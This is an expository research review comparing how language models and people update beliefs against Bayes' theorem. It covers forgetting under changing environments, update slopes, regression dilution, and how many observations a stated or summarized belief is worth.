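### When forgetting is optimal

In a changing world, an ideal observer forgets too. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, review the theory, which comes from research on how people and animals accumulate evidence. Suppose someone may secretly swap coin A for coin B, or back again, before each toss, with a probability *h* known as the *hazard rate*. The observer's old belief then needs a correction before the next toss. The coin is A now if it was A and stayed, or if it was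 B and someone swapped it. Writing *L* for the log-odds in favour of A, the full update is

$$L_t = \log\frac{P(x_t\mid A)}{P(x_t\mid B)} + \log\frac{(1-h)\,e^{L_{t-1}}+h}{h\,e^{L_{t-1}}+(1-h)}$$

When *h* = 0, the last term is the old log-odds, so evidence accumulates perfectly. When *h* = 1/2, the last term is zero, so only the latest toss matters.

Between these extremes, the observer loses some of its evidence between tosses, and it loses a larger share when its belief is stronger. With *h* = 0.05, a belief of 60% in A falls to 59%, which preserves 90% of its log-odds, while a belief of 98.3% falls to 93.5%, which preserves only 66%. The belief carried over to the next toss cannot exceed 95%, since there is always a 5% chance that the coin has just changed.

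A fixed φ therefore only approximates optimal forgetting. The approximation works best near even odds, where the exact rule multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − 2*h*. In that range, φ = 0.95 is right for a world that changes on average once every forty observations.

The approximation can still be good. Piet, El Hady and Brody (2017), in *Rats optimally accumulate and discount evidence in a dynamic environment*, played clicks to rats from two speakers. One speaker clicked faster than the other, and the faster side switched at random. The sound stopped after half a second to two seconds, and the rats earned water by choosing the side that was faster at the end. Piet and colleagues calculated that a simple proportional leak, which φ describes, would be nearly as accurate as the exact rule if its rate suited the task.

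The best rate of forgetting depends on sensory noise as well as the hazard rate. Rats sometimes mistake which side a click came from, which makes each click less informative. The optimal listener then forgets more slowly, because it needs more clicks to reach a conclusion. When Piet and colleagues took this noise into account, they found that the rats' rate of forgetting was close to optimal. The rats also switched between long and short memories when the experimenters changed how often the faster-clicking side alternated.

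Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2019) point out in *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* that a proportional leak has to be retuned whenever the click rates or the hazard rate change, whereas the discounting parameter in the exact rule is the hazard rate itself. So a fitted φ does not directly measure how often a learner expects change, and an ideal learner could have different values on different tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that each family of models had a characteristic φ across both of their tasks. That looks more like a fixed habit than tuning to the task, although both tasks had a single change at the same point.

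Transformers can learn to discount older evidence when doing so improves their predictions on the training data. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed somewhere between the tenth and the twentieth. The networks closely matched a Bayesian learner that weighs every possible time of the change. Networks that were not given the time in advance predicted less accurately before the change, because they were already allowing for it. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied a simplified form of attention with an adjustable gate on past inputs. On tasks that drift gradually, the gate learned to favor recent inputs, which lowered the error.

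Ordinary text also changes subject, speaker and style without warning, so a language model may have learned to expect change in any sequence, including a list of coin tosses. Neither experiment tests this. If it is true, part of the forgetting would be a reasonable response to the training data, even though it is unsuitable for a coin whose bias stays the same.

### Tests in a stable world

A fair test of forgetting needs a source that stays the same and a prompt that makes this clear. The order of the outcomes must be randomized to separate the effect of a toss's position from that of its outcome. The analysis should also allow early evidence to count for more than late evidence, which is impossible if φ is capped at one.

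*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) meets most of these conditions. In each game, a model presses four buttons that show red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the model must identify the odd one. The odd button never changes during a game. Guiomar and colleagues fit a memory parameter that is zero for perfect memory, positive for a forgetful learner and negative for a stubborn learner, which gives early evidence the most weight.

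Weak models fell on both sides of zero, and strong ones were close to it. Extended reasoning usually moved a model towards zero. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was stubborn when it reasoned little. In one game it stuck with button C after the evidence shifted to button A around the eleventh press. With more reasoning, it followed the evidence. A fit like Zhang and colleagues' would have put the stubborn version at or near the cap, as if it had perfect memory. The estimates are least reliable for the weakest models, because nearly random choices reveal little about memory.

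In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) use a task in which it doesn't matter whether the source is stable. They show a model 20 to 60 letters, one per turn of a conversation, and ask which of two target letters appeared more often. Since the question is about the sequence itself, every occurrence of a target letter should count equally. They measure the actual weights by regressing the model's final preference on the letter at each position, using 200 sequences per condition.

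When seven models answered directly, the last letters had by far the most influence on average. The middle letters had little, and the first had slightly more. This partly resembles forgetting, but a single φ does not describe it, because the weights would then rise steadily from the first letter to the last. With φ = 0.95 and 40 letters, the first would have 14% of the last one's weight. When the models reasoned before answering, the weights became nearly equal. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down running counts.

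When the models answered directly, they became more confident but less accurate over ten games in one conversation, even with feedback after each game, and the last letter's influence grew. Xue and colleagues caution that the pattern might differ if all the letters appeared in a single message. They tested no model that uses more than 12 billion parameters per token, so the largest models may behave differently.

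Even when they answer without reasoning, language models do not always give later evidence more weight. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Qwen3 gave a piece of evidence more weight when it came first of ten than when it came later.

Li and colleagues found something like a memory limit with a coin of fixed bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, a record of 64 tosses carried only as much weight as 17 new observations, hardly more than a record of 32 did. A filter with φ = 0.94 would produce about the same result. But a limit on the total weight does not show that the model discounted older tosses more, because a model that spread the same total evenly over the whole record would have the same limit.

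## Comparing observed updates with those Bayes' theorem requires

Fitting α or φ requires choosing the form of the discount in advance, whereas a regression assumes less about that form. Researchers calculate how much each piece of evidence should change a model's log-odds, measure how much it does, and fit a line to the observed changes plotted against the calculated ones. The gradient of that line, called the *update slope*, is one for an ideal observer and below one for a learner that under-reacts on average. The difficulty is in calculating how much the log-odds should change, especially when the evidence is a sentence rather than a coin toss.

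### Conservatism in human judgment

The method comes from research on people. In a well-known version of the bookbag-and-poker-chip task, which the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag holds 70% red chips and the other 30%. Someone picks a bag at random, draws twelve chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. There are four more red chips than blue, and each extra red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, which brings its probability to 0.97. Most people answer between 0.7 and 0.8. An answer of 0.75 moves the log-odds by 1.10, about a third of the 3.39 that Bayes' theorem requires. Edwards's rule of thumb was that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should, which corresponds to slopes between 0.2 and 0.5.

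Psychologists disagreed about why people updated too little. People might misjudge how informative a chip is, or judge each chip correctly but combine the evidence badly, or hold the right belief but avoid stating extreme numbers. Asking people for the likelihoods as well can separate the first two explanations. If their final answer matches the one their own likelihoods imply, the mistake is in the likelihoods.

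The economist David Grether turned the comparison into a regression in 1980:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = a + b\,\log(\text{Bayes factor}) + c\,\log(\text{prior odds})$$

An ideal observer has *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 1. A *b* below one indicates conservatism, and a *c* below one indicates neglect of the prior. People also make errors other than conservatism. Grether's participants tended to give the sample too much weight relative to the prior, and people tend to overreact to a striking proportion in a small sample.

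An average slope of one half, which looks like classic conservatism, can arise without anyone moving half as far as they should. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people watched an AI system give right and wrong answers and repeatedly reported how accurate they expected it to be. The slope of their reported changes on the Bayesian ones (in probability, not log-odds) was 0.494. However, 67% of the reports did not change at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.949. This second slope does not show that people update correctly when they update, because people who round their reports, or report only the larger changes in their belief, would produce the same pattern.

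### Taking the likelihoods from the model

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues apply the method to language models. One of their texts opens with a remark about literature and continues "My favourite author is". The probabilities the model gives to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words determine the prior odds. They then insert a sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers, and the new probabilities of the two names determine the posterior odds. To measure the likelihoods, they name the favourite author first and record the probability the model gives to the words "social observers" afterwards. Each measurement uses a separate run of the model.

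For two names *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> and a piece of evidence *x*, the two quantities are

$$\text{required}=\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \text{observed}=\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 2% to Austen and 4% to Shakespeare before the evidence, and 5% and 3% after it. The log-odds in favour of Austen rise from −0.69 to 0.51, an observed update of 1.20. If the model assigns "social observers" six times the probability after Austen's name as after Shakespeare's, the required update is log 6 = 1.79, so the observed update is about two thirds of the required one.

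GPT-4o generated the test material in ten categories, each with at least five names, twenty pieces of evidence and three openings. This gave 6,460 combinations of a pair of names, a piece of evidence and an opening. The published table covers two models from each of five families. The models have 0.14 to 14.8 billion parameters and were only pre-trained, without instruction tuning.

This design builds the ideal observer from the model's own probabilities, so a model that associated social observers with Shakespeare could get a perfect score if the association were equally strong in both directions. The test therefore measures how a model combines evidence, the subject of the second explanation for humans, and cannot detect whether the model misjudges what the evidence means.

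Bayes' theorem also relates probabilities within a single joint distribution, but the likelihoods here come from texts that name the author first and the posteriors from texts that name the author last. People may write different things in the two orders. For example, someone who has just named Austen might go on to mention irony, but someone who starts with irony might be leading up to Oscar Wilde. A model that predicted text perfectly might therefore not have a slope of one.

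Asking a model to state its likelihoods as numbers creates a different problem, because the model may answer zero. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared how probable a clue about air traffic control would be for a pilot and for a flight attendant. Claude and GPT-4o nearly always gave zero for the flight attendant, which makes the likelihood ratio infinite. Claude did so in all of its answers about men and 91% of those about women, compared with about 24% of people's answers. An infinite required update cannot be used in a regression, and the planned statistical test on the models' ratios could not be run. Token probabilities avoid exact zeros, although they are extremely small for long strings.

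### Tracking the evidence and moving far enough

Imran and colleagues' main measure is the correlation between the required and observed updates, which they call the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient*. It measures how closely the updates track the evidence, while the slope measures how large they are relative to the required updates. A model that always updated by exactly 30% of the required amount would have a correlation of one and a slope of 0.3. A model that updated by twice the required amount half the time, and not at all the rest of the time, would have a slope of one and a much lower correlation.

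The correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. They rose with model size in every family, except for one reversal between two GPT-2 models. Across all models, they were strongly related to the logarithm of the number of parameters (r = 0.906). But the best model in the table updated in the required direction in only 76% of cases.

The slopes ranged from 0.295 to 0.482, within Edwards's range for people. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the experimenters knew the likelihoods in the human tasks. Model size helped less consistently here. Between GPT-2 models of 0.14 and 1.61 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.477 to 0.595, but the slope fell from 0.351 to 0.329.

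Imran and colleagues preferred the correlation to a simpler measure, the average squared difference between required and observed updates, because an uninformative model can get a perfect score on the simpler measure. If a model gives every token the same probability, Bayes' theorem applied to its own probabilities requires no updates, and the model makes none. They suspect that measures of this sort explain why an earlier comparison found no gain in consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since a more confident model makes larger updates and so can have larger errors.

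### How noise flattens the slope

Imran and colleagues say it is unclear why every model under-updated, but they suspect the evidence strings are the cause. The slope was lower where the strings were less probable, and the strings were far less probable than the names. The names had at most three tokens, while one of the sample strings about novelists has more than thirty words.

Long strings could lower the slope even if the model updated perfectly. The log-probability of a string is a sum over its tokens, and every term reflects details of wording that have little to do with the author's identity. The calculated update is then the update that the evidence really requires plus noise. This noise spreads the points horizontally without moving them vertically, which makes the best-fitting line less steep, an effect known as *regression dilution*.

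Write *X* for the update that the evidence really requires, *x* = *X* + *u* for the calculated one and *y* = β*X* + *e* for the observed one, where β is the true slope. If the errors *u* and *e* are independent of *X* and of each other, the fitted slope is

$$b=\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{var}(X)}{\operatorname{var}(X)+\operatorname{var}(u)}$$

When the noise varies as much as the real signal, an ideal observer has a fitted slope of 0.5. The size of the noise is unknown here, but the correlation *r* limits it, because noise that halved the slope would also scatter the points. Dividing the fitted slope by the squared correlation gives

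$$\frac{b}{r^2}=\beta+\frac{\operatorname{var}(e)}{\beta\,\operatorname{var}(X)}$$

This is never less than β. The true slope therefore lies between *b* and *b*/*r*². It equals *b* if all the noise is in the observed updates, and *b*/*r*² if all of it is in the calculated ones.

For the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the fitted slope is 0.457 and the correlation is 0.739, so the true slope lies between 0.46 and 0.84. Independent noise alone cannot explain the shortfall. To flatten a slope of one to 0.457, it would have to make up 54% of the variance in the calculated updates, and the correlation could then be no higher than 0.68. Applying the same formula to the other published figures gives these bounds:

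| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Fitted slope (lower bound) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 1.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 1.33 |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.85 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.88 |
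| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.87 |

The upper bound exceeds one for the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models, so their low slopes are compatible with correct updating on average, or even with over-reaction. The other eight models under-react even after the most generous allowance for noise, though the under-reaction could be as little as 7% for the larger GPT-2. The ranges are too wide to rank the models by slope.

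The errors in the calculated and observed updates may well not be independent, because both updates come from the same names and evidence, and a quirk of wording can affect both. If the model associates the word "dramatic" with Shakespeare whatever the sentence means, the word raises both the likelihood and the posterior. This would steepen the fitted line, so the true slope could be lower than the fitted one.

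Neglect of the prior could have the opposite effect. Imran and colleagues subtract the full prior log-odds from the posterior log-odds, which amounts to setting Grether's *c* to one. A model that gives its prior less than full weight after receiving the evidence therefore appears to move towards the less favoured name. If the favoured name also tends to make the evidence strings more probable, this apparent movement cancels part of the response to the evidence, and the true slope could be above the upper bound.

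The bounds are also less precise than they would be with 6,460 independent cases. Five names form ten pairs, but the log-odds for four of those pairs determine the other six. Every pair uses the same twenty pieces of evidence.

Writing each piece of evidence in several ways and averaging the calculated updates would reduce the noise from wording and leave any real shortfall in place. The lower slopes for improbable strings do not by themselves show that this noise causes the shortfall, because a model might actually under-react to long or unusual evidence.

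### Games with known likelihoods

Another solution is to use evidence whose strength the experimenter controls. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu had models play repeated games against an opponent of one of two types. Each type chooses between actions A and B with fixed probabilities. If the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A in any round should raise the log odds of the first type by log 2 ≈ 0.69. Wording adds no noise to this required update, so regression dilution cannot explain a low slope.

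Sobotka and colleagues measured the model's beliefs by asking it about the opponent and by training a *linear probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts the opponent's type from the language model's internal activations. Early in the games, updates read from the probe tracked the required updates much better than updates in the stated beliefs did. By round ten, however, the correlation between the probe-based updates and the required ones had fallen below half its initial value. For Llama 3.1 70B, the slope that started near one and later fell below it was calculated from the probe-based beliefs.

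This is stronger evidence of under-reaction than a low slope with elicited likelihoods, but the probe itself could lower the slope. Random errors in its readings would lower the correlation without changing the slope, but a probe trained to predict the opponent's type also learns to give cautious estimates when the activations contain less usable information. The falling slope could therefore mean that the model gives new actions less weight, or that information about them becomes harder for a linear probe to extract.

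### A small shift after sixteen findings

Scientific evidence rarely has a known Bayes factor. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues gave models hypotheses, such as that a particular drug raises the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. They asked each model how likely each hypothesis was, first with no evidence and then with one to sixteen findings from published data. Some findings were closely related to the hypothesis, such as the same drug's effect on other cells, and others were unrelated. A measurement the models did not see determined whether the hypothesis counted as true.

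Igoe and colleagues express the shifts in *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a Bayes factor, and count shifts towards the truth as positive. After sixteen findings, Claude Opus 5 had moved by an average of +1.39 decibans and Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, by +4.37. These shifts multiply the odds of the correct answer by 1.38 and 2.74, which would raise a probability of 50% to 58% and 73%.

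One head from the coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time provides 1.76 decibans of evidence for the 60% bias. Sixteen findings therefore moved Claude Opus 5 less than one toss of that coin should move an ideal observer.

The average shift of 1.39 decibans is small, but it shows discounting only if the findings deserved more weight, and many deserved very little. In the part of the test about drugs, 88% of the findings were statistically inconclusive and more than a third were deliberately unrelated to the hypothesis. A third of the cases contained no significant related finding. Good evidence can also point the wrong way, so an ideal observer would sometimes move away from the truth, which lowers the average. Without an independent figure for the strength of the evidence, the shift could be too small, too large or about right.

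Igoe and colleagues used the outcomes to tell these possibilities apart. An update of +3 decibans doubles the odds a model gives to a hypothesis. If such updates are the right size, hypotheses that receive them should turn out true at twice the odds of hypotheses to which the model first gave the same odds but then barely updated. They sorted updates by size and fitted a line to the change in the actual odds against the change in the model's odds.

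Here the model's update is on the horizontal axis, so a slope below one means that the updates were too large, the opposite of what it means for Imran and colleagues' slope. Every model's slope was below one. The highest was 0.89, for a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to give calibrated probabilities, and this was the only model whose confidence interval included one. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Its forecasts moved furthest towards the truth, but they were also the least accurate, and worse than a constant answer of 50%.

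Claude Opus 5 also over-reacted by this measure, despite having the smallest total shift. Both can be true if many of its updates responded to findings that did not predict the outcome, and these updates partly cancelled each other out.

Regression dilution affects this test too, but here it exaggerates over-reaction. Most of the models generated one sampled answer for each amount of evidence, and random variation between answers adds noise to the updates on the horizontal axis, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. One of their trained models computes its probability without sampling, so it avoids this problem, and its slope was still 0.41. For the other models, the amount of over-reaction is uncertain.

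The calculation also leaves out updates of exactly zero, which made up 1% of updates for the model that does not sample but 68% for the model with the slope of 0.89. A slope fitted only to nonzero updates does not measure how often a model ignored evidence it should have used, and the same limitation applies to Biswas and colleagues' human participants.

### Over-reaction to contrary advice

The clearest cases of over-reaction come from advice with a stated accuracy. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told each model what another language model had answered and how often the other model was right. The other model was fictitious, so the researchers could set its answer and accuracy. The work later appeared in *Nature Machine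 Intelligence*, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

The ideal observer starts with the model's initial confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues read from token probabilities and adjusted to match the model's actual accuracy. It assumes the advice is as accurate as stated. If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds that the answer is right fall from 4 to 4 × 3/7 = 1.71, or a probability of 63%, so the model should lose some confidence but keep its answer.

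When Gemma 3 12B's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence by 2.58 times the Bayesian amount on average, whereas supporting advice moved it by 1.095 times. In the example, a drop of that size would leave the model with 37% confidence in its original answer, so it would switch. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

These figures are averages of ratios between changes in probability, not update slopes, and a ratio can become very large when the required change is small. But the over-reaction is visible without any ratio. Some of the advice came with a stated accuracy of 50%, which the prompt explained was random chance. Such advice requires no update, but Gemma changed its answer more than half the time when its initial confidence was below about 77%.

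Models can also react to text that contains no evidence on the question. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with passages that belonged to other questions. Average stated confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.93 to 0.86 for GPT-4o. The comparison is loose because the models reported confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change. Still, the result shows why an experiment needs a condition with neutral text. Without one, researchers could mistake a general loss of confidence for a response to the evidence.

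Kumaran and colleagues included such a condition and found a second bias. When the prompt displayed Gemma's own first answer, the model's confidence in that answer rose by about 0.21, though it had received no new information. Opposing advice then changed its answer in only 39% of cases, compared with 85% when the first answer was hidden. Its final confidence averaged 0.09 above the ideal observer's when the answer was displayed and 0.30 below it when the answer was hidden. A researcher who tested the model only with the answer displayed would conclude that it gave contrary advice too little weight. After subtracting the boost from seeing its own answer, however, Kumaran and colleagues found that the model reacted to the advice twice as strongly as Bayes' theorem requires.

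## Measuring how many observations a belief is worth

The more evidence a belief already rests on, the less a new observation should move it. An experimenter knows how much evidence that is when all of it is in the prompt, but not when the belief comes from an instruction, a reported figure or the model's training. To estimate it, Li and colleagues give a model a belief, add new observations, and infer from the model's next prediction how many observations the original belief was worth.

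The *content* of a belief is what it predicts now, and its *weight* is the number of new observations that the prediction is worth. An ideal observer would make the same prediction after seeing one head in two coin tosses as after seeing 20 heads in 40, but the belief would have a weight of 2 in the first case and 40 in the second.

### An exchange rate between old and new evidence

Suppose the old evidence covers *n* tosses, of which a proportion *q*<sub>old</sub> were heads, and *m* new tosses follow with a proportion *q*<sub>new</sub>. Li and colleagues vary both proportions and fit the model's final prediction *p* with

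$$p = c + a\,q_{\text{old}} + S\,q_{\text{new}}$$

The slope *a* is the influence that the old evidence still has, and *S* is the influence of the new tosses. The weight is the ratio of the two, multiplied by the number of new tosses:

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer whose prior has strength *w*<sub>0</sub> and mean μ, the prediction is

$$p = \frac{w_0\,\mu + n\,q_{\text{old}} + m\,q_{\text{new}}}{w_0+n+m}$$

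so *a* = *n*/(*w*<sub>0</sub> + *n* + *m*) and *S* = *m*/(*w*<sub>0</sub> + *n* + *m*). The denominators cancel, which leaves *w* = *n* for any prior strength.

With 64 old tosses, 16 new ones and a uniform prior, *a* is 64/82 = 0.78 and *S* is 16/82 = 0.195, so the weight is 64. A learner that strongly expects a fair coin, with a prior worth 100 observations, has slopes of only 0.36 and 0.09, but their ratio is still four, so the weight is still 64. The weight also stays the same if a model reports muted answers that halve the distance between its belief and 0.5, because both slopes halve.

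In other tests, strong priors and muted answers can both look like discounting. When the prompt contained no earlier evidence, Llama-3.1-8B's stated estimates responded to new tosses as if its prior were worth 887 observations. An ideal observer with that prior would follow a 64-toss record with a slope of 64/951, or 0.07. Llama's slope was 0.02, so a strong prior could account for most of its failure to report a coin's bias. However, the probability it gave to heads as the next token responded as if the prior were worth only 14 observations, and an ideal observer could not have both priors.

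The cancellation also hides some real discounting. Applying the formula to invented learners shows which kinds it can detect:

| Learner | Weight of 64 old tosses, measured with 16 new ones |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer, with any prior | 64 |
| Every toss at half weight | 64 |
| Total evidence shrinks as the record grows | 64 |
| Later tosses add less (*N* tosses count as √*N*) | 136 |
| Old evidence keeps 95% of its weight per toss | 12 |

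If each toss adds less than the one before, the new tosses have little influence and the record looks heavier than it is. Forgetting makes it look lighter. A weight below 64 means a model gives old evidence too little influence *relative to new evidence*.

### Four ways to convey the same belief

Each of Li and colleagues' standard prompts describes a coin with an unknown but fixed probability of heads and independent tosses, so the model has no stated reason to expect a change. One line then conveys a belief about the coin. This line may be a record of 8 to 64 tosses, either written out as H and T or summarized as counts, a probability reported by a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55%, or an instruction to assume a certain probability. The new tosses follow on their own line under a short heading. There are usually sixteen, with either 25% or 75% heads.

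The researchers measure the model's prediction in two ways. They read the probability it assigns to H as the next token, and they ask it to estimate either how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss. An ideal observer would give the same figure each time.

The nine models have open weights and between 8 and 397 billion parameters. Li and colleagues calculated the estimates from token probabilities for the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, and from sampled answers for the other three. None of the models wrote out any reasoning in the main experiment.

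The next-token readout gave interpretable weights only for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-3-12B's next-token probabilities, for example, moved against the new evidence, and Gemma-3-27B's were too close to zero or one to be usable.

### What 64 observations are worth

The table gives the weights of stated estimates. Every entry would be 64 for an ideal observer.

| Model | Expected count: record | Expected count: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
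|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Every record was worth between 20 and 53 observations, fewer than the 64 it contained. Summaries were worth between 9 and 151, so replacing a record with its counts can make a belief either easier or harder to change. For example, suppose a model predicts 0.50 after 64 tosses and then sees twelve heads in sixteen more. Ignoring the prior, its prediction should rise to 0.55. It would rise to 0.66 if the model treated the first 64 tosses as 9 observations, and only to 0.52 if it treated them as 151.

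The weights were no closer to 64 in larger models. They were off by an average factor of 2.1 in the three smallest models, 2.1 in the next three and 2.5 in the largest. But the evidence on size is narrower than the range of 8 to 397 billion parameters suggests, because the three largest are all Qwen models and each uses only 10 to 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than Qwen3-32B uses.

The three largest models treated records and summaries more alike. When asked about the next toss, they gave both forms nearly equal weight, but too little. An ideal observer's slopes would be 0.78 on the old evidence and 0.20 on the new, while these models' slopes were 0.50 to 0.65 on the old and 0.32 to 0.38 on the new.

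A high weight can also be an average of very different answers, none of which need reflect a belief of that weight. In Qwen3-235B, a summary was worth 100 observations under the expected-count question. After the new tosses, 74% of the model's answers repeated the proportion from the summary, and most of the others took the new tosses into account in some way.

Li and colleagues also ran a comparison that does not depend on the regression. They paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had produced the same next-toss estimate, to within 0.02, and then added the same sixteen tosses to both. An ideal observer's estimate would be 0.098 higher if 75% of the added tosses were heads than if 25% were. Qwen3-32B came very close, with differences of 0.096 for records and 0.101 for summaries. The differences were 0.153 for records and 0.238 for summaries in Gemma-3-27B, and 0.110 and 0.044 in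 Qwen3.8-27B. In Gemma-3-27B and the three smallest models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far when the model started from a summary as when it started from a record.

The estimates in these pairs were equal, but they shifted differently in response to the same evidence. This is a practical problem for systems that compress a long conversation into a summary. A developer who checked only that the model gave the same answer before and after the compression would miss the change in weight.

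### The effect of layout

In the next-token readout, the three usable models differ in how the weight of a record depends on its length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the weight levelled off at about 17 observations. In Qwen3-8B, it stayed between 3 and 7 at every length. In Qwen3.8-27B, records of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tosses were worth 2.5, 4.3, 8.6 and 21 observations, or roughly a third of their length.

Steady forgetting fits Llama-3.1-8B fairly well. A filter needs a factor of about 0.96 to give this weight, slightly more than the 0.94 implied by a memory limit of 17 tosses, because the record keeps losing weight while the sixteen new tosses arrive. The same filter would make a record of eight tosses worth about 5 observations, and control runs gave 4.6 and 6.5. Steady forgetting does not fit Qwen3.8-27B. The weight of the same 64 tosses rose from 15 after eight new tosses to 27 after 32, whereas forgetting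 would have lowered it.

The position of a line break had an even larger effect. At the end of a 64-toss record, an ideal observer responds to sixteen new tosses with a slope of 0.20, wherever they appear on the page. The models responded as follows:

| Model | New tosses on their own line | New tosses on the record's line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |

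All three models over-reacted to new tosses under a separate heading. When the same tosses continued the record's line, Llama ignored them and Qwen3-8B nearly did. Qwen3.8-27B gave them too little weight relative to the record. Its slope on the new tosses was 0.18, close to the ideal, but this readout exaggerates all slopes, and the model's slope on the old record was much larger than the ideal 0.78. The record was therefore worth 111 observations for this model in this layout, compared with 21 when the new tosses had their own line.

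No single discount factor can produce weights of both 21 and 111. A forgetting factor below one always gives a weight below 64. If later tosses added less evidence than earlier ones, the weight could be 111 but not 21. Multiplying all the evidence by a constant would leave the weight at 64.

Splitting up the old record also changed its weight, but the effect differed between models. In Qwen3.8-27B, 64 tosses had a weight of 28 under one session heading and 9 under eight. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding a single heading lowered the weight from 17 to 11, but with two, four or eight headings it was between 17 and 19.

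The unit of measurement also varies with how the new tosses are presented. Sixteen new tosses given as a count moved the stated estimate about twice as far as the same tosses written out. When Li and colleagues used counts as the new evidence in the three smallest models, summaries of 8 tosses were worth 12 to 19 observations and summaries of 64 were worth 45 to 72. These values are closer to the ideal than the same models' values under the next-toss question with written-out tosses. Part of the apparent error therefore comes from comparing evidence in two different forms. This mismatch cannot explain the low weight of records, where both the old and the new evidence are written-out tosses.

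### Reported probabilities

Even for an ideal observer, the weight of a reported probability depends on whether new coin tosses are compatible with it. Li and colleagues describe an observer who thinks that the source is right with probability *r* and otherwise provides no information. Suppose *r* is 0.95 and the source reports a 25% chance of heads. If four of the next sixteen tosses land heads, the observer becomes 99% sure that the source was right. If twelve do, that confidence falls to 1%, and the observer predicts heads with probability 0.72, based almost entirely on the tosses.

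Of the six models with up to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B both trusted an unreliable source less from the start and moved further from that source's report after the new tosses. In some of the other models, the wording of the question mattered more than the source's reliability. Llama-3.1-8B kept the reported rate whatever the new tosses showed when the question was about the next hundred tosses, but the same report was worth 54 observations when the question was about only the next toss. The same change in wording reduced the report's weight in Qwen3-8B from 288 observations to 10.

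When a model is told to assume a probability, the tosses should not change it. None of the models revised the assumed probability under the expected-count question, but under the next-toss question, it was worth only about 50 observations in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

### Strength and weight in human judgment

Psychologists have found a similar insensitivity to the amount of evidence in people. Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a reprint of an article from 1992, start from two findings that seem to conflict. People are often too confident, yet in tasks like Edwards's bags of chips they are too cautious. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a research report to the US Air Force, attributes both errors to a single habit. People focus on the *strength* of evidence, such as the proportion of heads in a sample, and pay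 too little attention to its weight, such as the size of the sample. (Weight here is a property of the evidence. Li and colleagues use the word for a property of the resulting belief.)

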